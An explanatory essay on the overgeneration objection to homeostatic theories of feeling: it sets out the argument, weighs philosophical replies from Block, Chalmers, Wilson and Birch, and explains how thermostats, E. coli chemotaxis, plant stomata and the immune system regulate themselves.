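# The overgeneration objection to homeostatic theories of feeling

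## What does the overgeneration objection claim?

Homeostatic theories of feeling, found in neuroscience and philosophy, hold that conscious states such as hunger, thirst, pain and ease arise from the way a living body keeps itself within the limits in which it can survive. The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Anil Seth and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms each defend a version. The overgeneration objection is that these theories imply that far too many things have feelings. Bacteria, plants and immune systems regulate themselves, and so do thermostats in a limited sense. If self-regulation is enough to produce feeling, all of these feel, but most people think that at least some of them do not.

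### The vocabulary of regulation

Homeostasis means keeping a variable such as temperature or blood glucose within a range by correcting deviations from it, as the body does when it sweats on a hot day. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because conditions inside a healthy body vary within bounds (Billman 2020, *Homeostasis*). The set point is the value, or range of values, that a regulator acts to restore, and for human core temperature it is near 37 °C.

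Most homeostasis works by negative feedback. Billman breaks this into four parts: the variable, a sensor that measures it, a comparator that checks the measurement against the set point, and an effector that pushes the variable back. A toilet cistern has very simple versions of all four. When the water falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve, and water runs in until the float rises and shuts the valve. Ktesibios of Alexandria built a water clock on this principle in the third century BC.

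Allostasis is regulation that changes the body's state in advance of an expected need. For example, insulin can start to flow at the sight or smell of food, before sugar from the meal reaches the blood. *Stratodynamics* gives this example in its account of the 1988 work that introduced the idea of allostasis. Machines can do something similar. Billman describes a furnace that switches on as soon as somebody opens a window in winter, before the room cools.

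Interoception is the nervous system's sensing of the body's internal state, as when a person notices a full bladder. Bacteria and thermostats have sensors but no nervous system, so they don't have interoception in this sense.

The remaining terms concern experience. A feeling is a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as being thirsty. Affect is feeling that is good or bad for the one who has it, such as the relief of the first mouthful of water. Valence is the positive or negative character of a state, so nausea has negative valence and relief has positive valence. What follows relies on the distinction between responding to value and feeling it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar responds to value, because sugar is good for it, but this is not yet evidence that the sugar *feels* good to the bacterium.

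### The unrestricted claim

The simplest homeostatic theory ties good and bad feelings directly to movement towards or away from a target. In *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, a proposal for building artificial agents, Kelkar (2021) says that a deviation, or the prediction of one, has positive valence if the variable is heading towards its target state and negative valence if it is heading away. When a person's core temperature starts to drop on a cold night, this feels bad. Putting on a sweater helps to bring it back, and this feels good. *Conscious experience and emotion* adds that the set point itself is neutral, and that restoration is pleasant and perturbation unpleasant whatever the variable's absolute value.

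One can write the claim as a formula. Let *x* be the variable, *x\** its set point and *d* = |*x* − *x\**| the distance between them. Valence is then positive while *d* shrinks and negative while *d* grows:

*V* = −Δ*d* / Δ*t*

When a living room is at 17 °C, with the thermostat set to 20 °C and the radiator on, its distance from the set temperature is shrinking, so *V* is positive. The formula has no term for nerves, cells or life, and this omission gives rise to the overgeneration objection.

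Kelkar finds regulated variables almost everywhere. He counts the difference in proton concentration across a mitochondrion's membrane as one, and he thinks the same description may extend to bacterial colonies and whole societies. But he also says, in a single sentence, that the signals that track these variables may become "felt" only in certain brain systems. He therefore restricts feeling but not valence, and he doesn't explain what makes those brain systems special. Damasio's theory starts from a similar idea. As Solms summarises it in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, pleasant and unpleasant feelings register improving and worsening chances of survival and reproduction. Damasio goes on to add conditions, but the objection applies to this starting idea without them.

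### The argument and its premises

Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. If a system has homeostasis, it has feelings.
2. Room thermostats, bacteria, plants and immune systems have homeostasis.
3. Room thermostats, bacteria, plants and immune systems do not have feelings.
4. Therefore homeostasis does not suffice for feeling.

The argument is valid, and it needs only one of its examples to hold. A critic who comes to doubt that bacteria lack feeling can still rely on thermostats, so a defender of premise 1 has to answer every example.

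Premise 2 is open to a quibble about the word "homeostasis". Billman calls homeostasis a unique property of living organisms, which would exclude the thermostat by definition, while *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution* notes that people often use the term for control systems such as cruise control. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) draws a more substantive distinction between extrinsic regulation, as when a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and intrinsic regulation, as when an organism controls its own. A thermostat does nothing to maintain its own casing, wiring or power supply, which is a decent reason to treat it as a poor example of *self*-regulation. That reason doesn't exclude bacteria and plants, which regulate themselves in the full sense, and a robot that looks after its own battery would count as an intrinsic regulator too.

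*Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* challenges the standard view that the body regulates blood calcium and glucose around set points, and proposes a different model of how it keeps them steady. If this is right, theories that measure valence as distance from a set point need revising, for humans as well as for other systems. Premise 2 is unaffected, because it requires only that the systems in question correct deviations in some way.

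The objection depends most on premise 3, which has the least support. Nobody has a test for feeling in a bacterium. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) finds what it calls the "overgeneration problem" in any theory built on causation, persistence, feedback or self-maintenance, and adds corporations and databases to the usual examples. Its own theory excludes the thermostat because replacing it with an equivalent unit would preserve the whole control relation without interrupting any accumulated history. But it accepts that a bacterium is a minimal subject of experience if it meets the theory's conditions. So even a work that treats overgeneration as a serious problem does not accept premise 3 for the entire list.

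### Block on liberal and chauvinist theories

The worry predates homeostatic theories of feeling and goes back at least to the debate over functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role between inputs, outputs and other states. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block called a theory *liberal* if it ascribes mental properties to things that lack them and *chauvinist* if it withholds them from things that have them.

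One of Block's examples is a toy theory that defines pain as the state that skin damage causes and that in turn causes worry and a cry of "Ouch"; worry causes a wrinkled brow. Block observes that a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape recording and two internal states connected in this way would be easy to build and would feel no pain. His better-known example answers the reply that the toy theory is too simple. A billion people with two-way radios could in principle reproduce the full functional organisation of one human mind for an hour, and there would still be serious doubt whether the resulting system felt anything.

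A homeostatic theory is a functional theory in that it identifies feeling by what a process does, so it faces Block's dilemma. Block argued that every version of functionalism either attributes mental states to systems that lack them or denies them to systems that have them. A loose description of regulation would count thermostats as feeling, while one tied to the particular circuits of the mammalian brainstem would exclude an octopus even if it felt.

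Block also objected to excluding the awkward cases by stipulation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had stipulated that nothing capable of pain can be made up of parts that are each capable of pain, in order to rule out swarms of bees. Block replied with a thought experiment about colonists on a distant world whose bodies gradually come to consist of strange matter. Every particle of it is a tiny spaceship, and a tiny crew flies it so that it behaves exactly like an ordinary particle. The colonists' synapses work as before, so it is hard to believe that they would stop feeling pain, yet Putnam's rule implies that they would. A rule adopted only to exclude awkward cases can easily exclude the wrong ones too.

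Block's principle is that one should not accept a doctrine with an absurd conclusion if there is no independent reason to believe the conclusion, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine. Homeostatic theorists can support their doctrine by pointing out that hunger, thirst and breathlessness track the state of the body. But that evidence supports only some link between regulation and feeling, not the claim that regulation is enough for feeling, which is the claim that has the absurd consequence.

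Block himself distrusted bare intuition about what can feel. He wrote that no physical mechanism looks like a plausible seat of experience, "least of all a brain". People set this doubt aside for brains because they know that they have brains and that they feel, but nobody has comparable knowledge of whether a thermostat feels.

### Chalmers on the thermostat

The philosopher David Chalmers faced a similar problem in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He explored the idea that experience accompanies information. Since information is present wherever there is causation, the idea seems to imply that experience is everywhere too. Chalmers saw that one could either look for further constraints on which information matters or accept this result, and he thought the second option was worth considering.

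Chalmers described a thermostat as having three information states, one leading to heating, one to cooling and one to no action. If each comes with an experience, the experiences will be extremely simple, simpler than seeing plain black, white or grey. His main argument moves down a scale from complex systems to simple ones. Dogs have experiences, and very plausibly mice do too. Fish and slugs make fewer distinctions than mice but still make some. Small neural networks come below them, and the thermostat is at the bottom. Chalmers argued that any particular point at which experience might "wink out" looks arbitrary, and that a blurry boundary, like the one between bald and not bald, is hard to make sense of because it seems that there must be a fact about whether a system has experience.

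He then argued that anyone who finds the conscious thermostat crazy should name the property that it lacks and that experience obviously requires. In his view, the fact that it is not alive makes no principled difference. In a shorter piece, *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, he considered some candidates. Requiring the ability to report one's experiences would exclude dogs and cats. Introspection seems to be required for reflecting on experience rather than for having it. Complexity matters only if it makes some further function possible, and that function has proved hard to identify.

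Chalmers did not claim to have shown that thermostats feel. He called the wider issue "very much open" and allowed that the right constraint on information might exclude thermostats, though his hunch was that they might qualify anyway.

As a reply to the overgeneration objection, this amounts to rejecting premise 3, but it helps homeostatic theories less than one might expect. For Chalmers, the thermostat has experiences because it *discriminates* between states, and its role in regulating a room is irrelevant to the argument. His principle would also associate experience with a rock that expands and contracts. Nothing in his account makes the heating state pleasant or the cooling state unpleasant. If he is right, the thermostat may have feeling without affect, and homeostasis would have no special connection with feeling.

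Catherine Wilson (2018), in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, tries to explain why the idea of a conscious thermostat seems crazy. She suggests that if she had no language, never invented anything and behaved only as flexibly as the average cat, she would still be conscious. If she were only as flexible as a thermostat, it would be reasonable to conclude that she was not conscious, as it is with a corpse. She calls this answer sensible but incomplete, and argues further that consciousness evolved in animals that move and protect themselves, and that pain would be pointless for a creature unable to get away from what harms it. This makes a feeling thermostat unlikely, which is a fair reply to Chalmers. The argument is weaker against feeling in bacteria, which do move away from harmful chemicals. To exclude them, Wilson needs the further condition, which she takes from Richard Dawkins,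 that a sentient organism must have a nervous system.

### Three readings of "grounds"

Theorists often write that homeostasis grounds feeling, or that feeling is rooted in it. These phrases have at least three readings, and the objection applies more strongly to some than to others. Here *H* means "has homeostasis" and *F* means "has feelings".

*Sufficient*: whatever has homeostasis has feelings (*H* → *F*). This is premise 1, and the objection applies to it directly.

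The claim that homeostasis is necessary for feeling means that whatever has feelings has homeostasis (*F* → *H*). A counterexample would be a mind that feels but regulates nothing, so thermostats don't refute it. Kelkar commits himself to a claim of this type when he writes that valence is, by definition, available only where something affects the organism's homeostasis.

On the constitutive reading, feeling consists in homeostasis, as lightning consists in an electrical discharge. If homeostasis is all that feeling consists in, then it is both necessary and sufficient for feeling, and the objection applies again. If homeostasis is only one ingredient, then for these purposes the claim is just that feeling requires homeostasis.

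It is easy to move from claiming that a condition is necessary to claiming that it is also sufficient. *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* criticizes this move in a rival theory, which explains consciousness by how far the parts of a system work as an integrated whole. According to the paper, the theory treats conditions that might be necessary for consciousness as necessary and sufficient, without enough argument. The same mistake is easy to make with homeostatic theories. Evidence that human feelings depend on the regulation of the body is evidence that this regulation is necessary for feeling in humans. "Homeostasis explains feeling" may sound like a summary of that evidence, but it is a much stronger claim.

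### Excluded or merely undecided

Most homeostatic theorists respond to the objection by replacing the claim that homeostasis suffices for feeling with the claim that homeostasis plus a further condition *R* suffices. *R* is meant to exclude thermostats, but adding it is a weaker response than it seems.

Suppose a theorist stops claiming that homeostasis suffices for feeling and claims instead that anything with both homeostasis and *R* has feelings, where *R* is a nervous system that maps the state of the body. A tomato plant lacks *R*, so the revised claim is true whether or not the plant feels. The revised claim is weaker than the original and follows logically from it. By retreating to it, the theorist stops asserting that plants feel but does not deny it. To deny it, the theorist must also hold that *R* is necessary for feeling (*F* → *R*), which is a new claim that needs its own defence.

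| What the theorist claims | A system with homeostasis and *R* | A system with homeostasis but not *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostasis suffices | admitted | admitted |
| Homeostasis plus *R* suffices | admitted | undecided |
| *R* is necessary | undecided | excluded |
| Homeostasis plus *R* suffices, and *R* is necessary | admitted | excluded |

A theory in the second row escapes the overgeneration objection because it does not imply that thermostats feel. But it is still compatible with every thermostat feeling something. Only a theory in the bottom row can explain why thermostats feel nothing.

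That is hard, and Jonathan Birch (2020) explains why in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, using global workspace theory as his main example. On this theory, a mental content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, such as memory, planning and speech. The evidence comes from healthy adults who can report what they experience, so it supports the claim that the full human broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness but leaves open what happens in an animal with only part of one. If any broadcast network were enough, very simple robots would be conscious. To find out which parts are indispensable, researchers would first need to know which animals and brain-damaged patients are conscious, which is what they wanted to use the theory to find out. Birch calls the general problem the dilemma of demandingness, because demanding conditions are well supported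 in humans but settle few other cases, while less demanding ones cover more animals on weaker evidence.

Other proposals have the same gap. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* lists eight hallmarks, among them selective attention and an evaluative system, meant to be jointly sufficient for experience. This leaves open whether an animal with only seven of them has experience. *Insect Consciousness* compares several theories and identifies the central dispute as whether consciousness requires the neural structures seen in humans. Insects look unlikely to be conscious if it does, and quite possibly are conscious if it does not.

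One way to support the claim that *R* is necessary for a feeling is to check whether people who have lost *R* have lost the feeling too. For example, people with damage to the primary visual cortex often report seeing nothing in part of the visual field, yet they guess better than chance about what is there. This is good evidence that human conscious vision depends on this region, but we can infer little from it about animals that never had one. One might instead argue from what a system is made of, and Block himself has recently done something like this. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) reports a paper in which he presents, as a compelling alternative to computational theories, the view that the biological processes underlying the brain's computations are necessary for consciousness. If they are, ordinary thermostats and robots are excluded. Whether bacteria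 and plants are excluded as well would depend on which biological processes he has in mind.

### The possible replies

A defender of a homeostatic theory has five options.

- **Accept the result.** This means rejecting premise 3. For the living cases it leads to biopsychism, the view that every living thing feels.
- **Claim only necessity.** Premise 1 goes, and the thermostat with it, but the theory no longer tells us what is enough to make anything feel.
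- **Restrict the claim.** The main candidates for *R* are a nervous system that maps the body (Damasio), prediction (Seth), the weighing of several needs against one another (Solms), and precariousness, the condition of a system whose processes run down unless the whole system keeps renewing them.
- **Allow degrees.** Perhaps feeling fades as regulation gets simpler. A faint feeling is still a feeling, however, so this collapses into accepting the result unless the scale reaches zero somewhere, and then the theorist owes an account of where.
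- **Give up the theory.** Homeostasis might still help to explain which feelings an animal has, once something else has explained why it has any.

### Six test cases

The room thermostat is the simplest case because it controls only one variable, and that variable is a property of the room, not of the thermostat. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is alive and moves about but has no neurons. A plant has many cells but no neurons either. The immune system is unusual because it is part of an animal that may itself feel. It can even change the animal's set points. Kelkar describes how, in fever, immune signals raise the brain's target for body temperature. If an immune system had feelings, it would be unclear whether they belonged to it or to the animal.

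The two remaining cases are artificial. One is a robot that manages its own battery. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests that a low battery or a damaged sensor could give a robot stakes of its own, provided that these variables are part of the system controlling its behaviour and not just part of a text description. Engineers have already built similar robots. The robot in *Hedonic quality or reward?* had to maintain supplies of "food" and "drink". Adding a "pleasure" signal when it consumed one of them lowered its overall discomfort score but made its deficits more variable.

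The other is a simulated agent with needs. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, traces homeostatic emotions in learning systems to work by Gadanho and Hallam in 1998, in which "hunger" rose at each time step without resources and "pain" rose with collisions. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) goes much further by presenting an agent that ranks its homeostatic needs as a case study in conscious affect. The agent's needs are quantities in a program, and the computer running the program is no closer to breaking down when they go unmet.

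## How do thermostats, bacteria, plants and immune systems regulate themselves?

Most replies to the overgeneration objection claim that thermostats, bacteria, plants and immune systems lack something that feeling animals have, such as prediction or a stake in the outcome. Checking such a claim requires some knowledge of how these systems work. All four correct deviations, but in quite different ways.

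### The thermostat

A room thermostat works by the kind of negative feedback described earlier. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the first chapter of an engineering textbook, opens with the example of a thermostat that contains both the sensor and the comparator, which engineers call the controller. The thermostat turns the effector, a furnace, on or off.

A thermostat switches the furnace on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Without this gap, called the dead band, every small draught would start or stop the furnace. PNNL's *What is the thermostat dead band?*, a page from a US national laboratory, gives the example of a set point of 70 °F (about 21 °C) and a dead band of 2 degrees. The furnace stays off until the room cools to 68 °F, then runs until it is back at 70. At 69 °F the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last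 at 68 or at 70, so even this device stores one bit of information about its recent past.

A thermostat controls the temperature at its own sensor, which may differ from the temperature of the house. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed on the other side of the wall from his thermostat. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the heat reaches the thermostat, which keeps the furnace off, and his study gets cold.

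Switching between fully on and fully off makes the temperature swing up and down. Proportional control avoids this by scaling the correction to the error, the difference between the set point and the measured value. However, it can settle short of the set point, as in the textbook's simplified model of cruise control. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a 1% uphill slope takes off 5 mph. With the throttle fixed at the angle that gives 65 mph on the flat, the car slows to 60 on the hill. If the controller instead opens the throttle by 10 degrees for every 1 mph of error, the car does 64.36 mph on the flat and 64.31 on the hill. The slope now makes little difference, but the car never reaches 65, because at that speed the error would be zero and the throttle would be shut.

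More throttle per mph of error would reduce the shortfall, but too much can make a real system unstable, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound system squeals.

Integral control removes the shortfall. The controller adds up the error over time and sets the throttle according to the running total. As long as the car is even slightly slow, the total grows and the throttle opens further. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the car settles at a steady speed, that speed is 65 mph. The total then holds the throttle open even though no error remains. Industrial controllers commonly combine a proportional term, which reacts quickly, with an integral term, which removes the remaining error.

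### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* swims by rotating six to eight flagella, stiff filaments that work like corkscrews. Othmer, Xin and Xue (2013) explain in *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* that counterclockwise rotation gathers the flagella into a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run" for about a second. Clockwise rotation separates the bundle, and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second before it runs in a new direction.

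The bacterium moves towards food without steering. It tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising, so its runs in good directions last longer. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends. As biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains, it swims briefly and compares the current concentration with the recent one. This movement along a chemical gradient is called chemotaxis.

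The signal passes from the outside of the cell to the motors in four steps:

1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors in the cell membrane.
2. Binding inhibits CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors. CheA normally attaches phosphate groups to itself and passes them to a small protein, CheY.
3. CheY carrying a phosphate group diffuses to the motors and makes clockwise rotation more likely. When CheA slows down there is less of it, so the cell tumbles less.
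4. Another protein, CheZ, helps to remove the phosphate from CheY, so the level of the signal quickly follows the activity of CheA.

With these steps alone, a bacterium in a rich broth would hardly tumble at all and could not respond to a further rise in food. It avoids this by adapting. An enzyme called CheR adds methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them. Each methyl group raises the activity of CheA. CheA in turn activates CheB, which completes a feedback loop. When attractant arrives, CheA becomes less active, and so does CheB. CheR keeps adding methyl groups at its usual rate, so they build up on the receptors until CheA is as active as before.

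The motors react to a modest increase in attractant within about 0.2 seconds and return to normal after about four seconds. Recovery takes minutes if the increase is very large. Othmer and colleagues report that *E. coli* responds to aspartate concentrations spanning about five orders of magnitude, and that a change of one or two bound molecules per cell can trigger a response.

The number of methyl groups on the receptors is a short-term memory of how much attractant there was over the last seconds or minutes, and the cell's behaviour depends on how the present level compares with it. In *The cognitive cell*, Lyon (2015) includes this kind of memory in a bacterial "toolkit" of cognitive capacities. The toolkit also includes valence, which Lyon defines as the capacity to assign a value to the surroundings relative to the organism's own state, and which this report calls responding to value.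 When comparing broad and narrow definitions, Lyon puts "what it is like" under the narrow, human notion of awareness, not the broad one that the article applies to microbes.

Other bacteria use different versions of the machinery. *Deciphering Bacterial Chemorepulsion* (Fu and Feng, 2024) describes three separate adaptation systems in the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, where attractants activate CheA instead of inhibiting it. The stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* has neither CheR nor CheB and may adapt through another protein. A theory that tied feeling to the molecules in *E. coli* would therefore attribute feeling to some bacteria and not others for no obvious reason.

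### Why the adaptation is integral feedback

It is easy to see why methylation moves CheA's activity in the right direction, but harder to see why the activity returns exactly to its starting level, whatever the amount of attractant. Early models assumed that the cell's enzymes were present in just the right amounts, but the biocircuits chapter shows that amounts that work for one change in concentration fail for another.

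Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a better explanation. Suppose that CheR works at a constant rate because it always has more receptors than it can handle, and that CheB removes methyl groups only from *active* receptors. Let *A* be the activity of the receptor complexes and *m* their methylation. Then

d*m*/d*t* = *R* − *B* · *A* / (*K* + *A*)

where *R* is the constant rate of CheR, *B* is the top speed of CheB, and *K* is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. Methylation stops changing when the two rates are equal, which happens at one activity only:

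*A*₀ = *K* · *R* / (*B* − *R*)

This formula does not include the concentration of attractant. When activity is below *A*₀, methyl groups accumulate and raise it, and when activity is above *A*₀, the cell loses methyl groups and activity falls. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains this more generally by assuming that the rate of adding methyl groups falls as activity rises, while the rate of removing them grows, so the two curves can cross only once.

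The formula also shows that the target, *A*₀, depends on how much of each enzyme the cell has and how fast the enzymes work. A cell with more CheR will have a higher normal activity and tumble more, but it should adapt just as exactly. Barkai and Leibler tested this on a computer by randomly altering all the parameters of a more detailed model. When they doubled or halved each parameter, over 80% of the resulting models still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Adaptation time varied a lot.

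Alon, Surette and colleagues then tested the idea in living bacteria by changing the amounts of the proteins (*Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, 1999). In one set of experiments, they used a chemical to control how much CheR the cells made, and measured tumbling before and after adding a saturating dose of attractant. According to values that biocircuits digitised from their results, adaptation took about 22 minutes in the slowest bacteria and one minute in the fastest, and the normal tumbling rate ranged from about 0.2 to 0.65 per second. But the precision of adaptation, where 1 means a perfect return to the earlier rate, stayed between about 0.8 and 1.2. Bacteria with no CheR did not tumble.

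Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed mathematically in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that the Barkai–Leibler model contains integral control. They argued that any system that adapts perfectly despite large changes in its parts must contain some form of it, and suggested it may underlie many other homeostatic mechanisms.

Real cells only approximate perfect adaptation, which requires that the rate of methylation depend on activity alone and not on how many methyl groups are already attached. *Tethered particle motion of the adaptation enzyme CheR in bacterial chemotaxis* reports that in bacteria with only one type of receptor, the rate fell sharply as methyl groups accumulated.

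### A worked example

A simplified model makes the integral visible. Let *u* be the effect of the attractant, and suppose that methylation raises activity and attractant lowers it:

*A* = *m* − *u*

*Maxwell's demon in biochemical signal transduction with feedback loop* uses a similar straight-line approximation, in a model that also includes random noise. Suppose further that methylation changes in proportion to the error:

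d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*A*₀ − *A*)

The Barkai–Leibler equation reduces to this near its balance point. For example, if *R* = 1, *B* = 2 and *K* = 1, with time in minutes, then *A*₀ = 1 and *k* = 0.5 per minute. The approximation is rougher further from the balance point. At *A* = 0.5, it gives a rate of 0.25, whereas the full equation gives 0.33.

At first there is no attractant, so *u* = 0 and both *m* and *A* are 1. Then *u* jumps to 0.5 and stays there.

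| Minutes after the jump | Methylation *m* | Activity *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Activity immediately falls by half, which suppresses tumbling, and then recovers along the curve *A* = 1 − 0.5e^(−0.5*t*). Methylation ends 0.5 higher than it began, exactly matching the new level of attractant.

Adding up the changes in *m* over time gives

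*m*(*t*) = *m*(0) + *k* ∫ (*A*₀ − *A*) d*t*

The methylation level is therefore a running total of past errors, like the throttle setting under integral control. A pressure controller in a factory can follow the same equations. Let *A* be the steam pressure in a pipe, *m* the opening of the supply valve and *u* the steam the machines draw off. When the machines draw more, the pressure drops, and the controller opens the valve further until the pressure returns to its target. If following this control law were enough for feeling, the pressure controller would feel whatever the bacterium feels.

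The model also explains how the bacterium climbs a gradient. If *u* rises steadily by 0.1 per minute, methylation never quite catches up, and the activity settles at 0.8 until the rise stops. The cell therefore keeps making longer runs as long as conditions keep improving. Othmer and colleagues call the system a "derivative sensor" because it responds to how fast the concentration changes and not to a constant background.

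This case is a problem for the simplest homeostatic theory, which equates positive valence with movement towards a set point. When food arrives, *A* moves away from *A*₀, so the theory implies that the event has negative valence. It implies the same when a repellent arrives and *A* rises above *A*₀, although the bacterium swims towards food and away from repellents. A defender can reply that *A* is only a signal, and that valence belongs to variables on which the cell's survival depends. That reply seems sensible, but it means that some homeostatic loops have nothing to do with valence, and the defender then needs a way to tell which ones do.

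*E. coli* regulates many variables vital to its survival. It keeps its internal pH close to neutral in moderately acidic or alkaline surroundings, partly by pumping ions across its membrane. If the surrounding liquid becomes saltier, it takes up potassium and other substances that stop it from losing too much water. If heat damages its proteins, it makes more of the molecules that refold or destroy them. A critic who uses bacteria as a counterexample can cite these feedback loops without relying on chemotaxis.

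### Plants and water

A leaf takes in carbon dioxide and loses water through microscopic pores called stomata. Two guard cells surround each pore. When they take up water, they swell and bow apart, which opens the pore. When they lose water, they slacken and the pore closes.

When the soil dries, the plant produces more of a hormone called abscisic acid. Inside a guard cell, an enzyme called OST1 can start closing the pore, but other enzymes normally keep it inactive. Abscisic acid binds to a receptor, the receptor blocks those other enzymes, and OST1 becomes active. OST1 opens channels in the cell's membrane, and negatively charged ions such as chloride flow out. Potassium ions follow, and water follows the ions by osmosis. The guard cells go slack and the pore closes, usually within minutes.

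Closing the pores reduces water loss, so the leaf can recover. When it does, hormone production falls, the plant breaks down what is left, and the pores can open again. This is negative feedback with a sensor and an effector, but nobody can identify a single part that fixes the set point, as the dial does on a thermostat. The water content at which the pores close depends on how much hormone the plant makes, how strongly the guard cells react to it and what other signals reach them. This threshold differs between species. Maize keeps the water status of its leaves fairly steady as the soil dries, while in sunflower it falls much further.

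Guard cells also respond to light and to carbon dioxide. Blue light makes them pump out hydrogen ions, which leads them to take up potassium and water and so to open. A low level of carbon dioxide inside the leaf has a similar effect. On a bright, dry day these signals pull against abscisic acid, and the width of the pore is a compromise between getting carbon and saving water. (Many plants also start to open their pores shortly before dawn, with the help of an internal clock.)

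A leaf can have hundreds of pores per square millimetre, and each adjusts largely by itself. Hormones and other signals travelling through the plant partly coordinate them. The plant has no central place that collects information about all its pores and sends out instructions. A theory that says feeling requires such a place would need to explain why.

### The immune system after an infection

The immune system has to react strongly to an infection and then stop. In an infected cut, cells called macrophages detect molecules typical of bacteria and release inflammatory signals, including the proteins TNF, interleukin-1 and interleukin-6. Nearby blood vessels become leaky, and white blood cells called neutrophils move into the tissue, where they attack the bacteria and release signals that attract more neutrophils. This is positive feedback, which increases a deviation instead of correcting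 it. Over the next few days, T cells that recognise the particular microbe multiply, sometimes more than ten-thousandfold.

Several processes then reduce the immune response. Most basically, the microbes disappear, along with the molecules that triggered the response. Neutrophils are short-lived, and macrophages that eat the dead ones start to release signals that reduce inflammation, such as interleukin-10. Most of the T cells that multiplied also die within a few weeks.

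Regulatory T cells restrain other T cells, partly by consuming large amounts of interleukin-2, a protein that activated T cells produce and that helps T cells multiply. Regulatory T cells make hardly any of it themselves. When other T cells become more active, they produce more interleukin-2, which supports more regulatory T cells. These restrain the activity by using up the interleukin-2 and by removing some of the surface molecules that other cells need to activate T cells. In children born with a defect in FOXP3, a gene that regulatory T cells need, the immune system attacks the gut, skin and hormone-producing glands, usually from early infancy.

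The immune system also regulates the number of its own cells between infections. Resting T cells need the protein interleukin-7 to survive, and the body's tissues produce it at a roughly steady rate. If the number of T cells falls, each remaining cell gets more interleukin-7, so more of them survive and some divide. If there are too many, they compete for it and some die. The number of T cells stays within limits although no cell counts them or compares the count with a target.

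"Baseline" therefore means the state in which all these processes balance, and that state can shift. After an infection, some T cells remain as memory cells, so the immune system is better prepared for the same microbe. The immune system also relies partly on the nervous system to regulate itself. Inflammatory signals reach the brain, which causes the adrenal glands to release cortisol, and cortisol suppresses inflammation.

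### Regulating a room and regulating oneself

| System | What it regulates | What fixes the target | Controllers | Makes or repairs its own parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room thermostat | The temperature of a room | The user | One | No |
| *E. coli* | Its own chemistry and signalling | The amounts and properties of its proteins | Many | Yes |
| Plant | Its own water and gas exchange, among other things | The sensitivity of its cells and the balance of signals | Many | Yes |
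| Immune system | Its own cell numbers, and inflammation in the body | A balance between cell types, which infections can shift | Many | Partly, with supplies from the rest of the body |

The number of controllers doesn't separate organisms from machines. A modern car has separate control loops for its speed, engine temperature and cabin air, but having several loops doesn't make it a better candidate for feeling than a thermostat.

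The origin of the target looks more promising, but if it matters at all, it probably matters as a clue to whom the regulation benefits. A user sets a thermostat to 20 °C to be warm, and the warmth does nothing for the thermostat. Some newer thermostats learn a schedule from the movements of the people in the house, but the schedule still serves those people. Nobody chose the normal tumbling rate of a wild bacterium, which depends on the bacterium's own proteins, shaped by natural selection. However, people can choose it. Alon and colleagues did more or less that when they controlled how much CheR their bacteria produced. If bacteria had feelings, it would be odd to say that they would lose them in such an experiment.

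The earlier distinction between extrinsic regulation (of a room) and intrinsic regulation (of oneself) is more important. A thermostat that fails to keep a room warm still works in the cold, but a bacterium that fails to control its acidity or water content soon loses the ability to control anything, because its enzymes and membranes need the conditions they help maintain.

One could object that this depends on where one draws the boundary. If the system is the whole house, including its thermostat and furnace, then the house regulates its own temperature. It may even depend on doing so, since a hard frost can burst the heating pipes. A laptop is a clearer example because we don't need to redraw its boundary. It measures the temperature of its processor and speeds up the fan when the processor gets hot. If this failed completely, the heat could damage the circuits that control the fan. So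 some ordinary machines regulate themselves with respect to one variable.

But neither the house nor the laptop makes its own parts. *E. coli* builds the receptors, enzymes and motors described above, replaces damaged proteins and can produce a complete second bacterium in about 20 minutes under good conditions. Plants grow new roots and leaves and seal their wounds. The immune system is an intermediate case. Its cells repair themselves and divide, but new ones come from the bone marrow, and they all live on oxygen and food that other organs supply. It may be more accurate to call it a part of a self-maintaining animal than a self-maintaining system in its own right. (Biologists and philosophers who regard self-production as the mark of life call it autopoiesis.)

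The ordinary thermostat is therefore a weaker counterexample than the bacterium. A homeostatic theorist can exclude it with little change to the theory by specifying that only *self*-regulation produces feeling, since the evidence for the theory comes from bodies that regulate themselves. To exclude the laptop, the theorist must also require that a system maintain its own parts. The bacterium meets both requirements, so excluding it would take a further condition.

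## Could every living thing feel?

A homeostatic theorist can answer the objection about bacteria and plants by accepting that they feel. The overgeneration objection depends on the premise that they don't, and nobody has a test that would establish it. Theorists who accept biopsychism, the view that every living thing feels, reject this premise for organisms and keep the link between regulation and feeling.

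### Haeckel's classification

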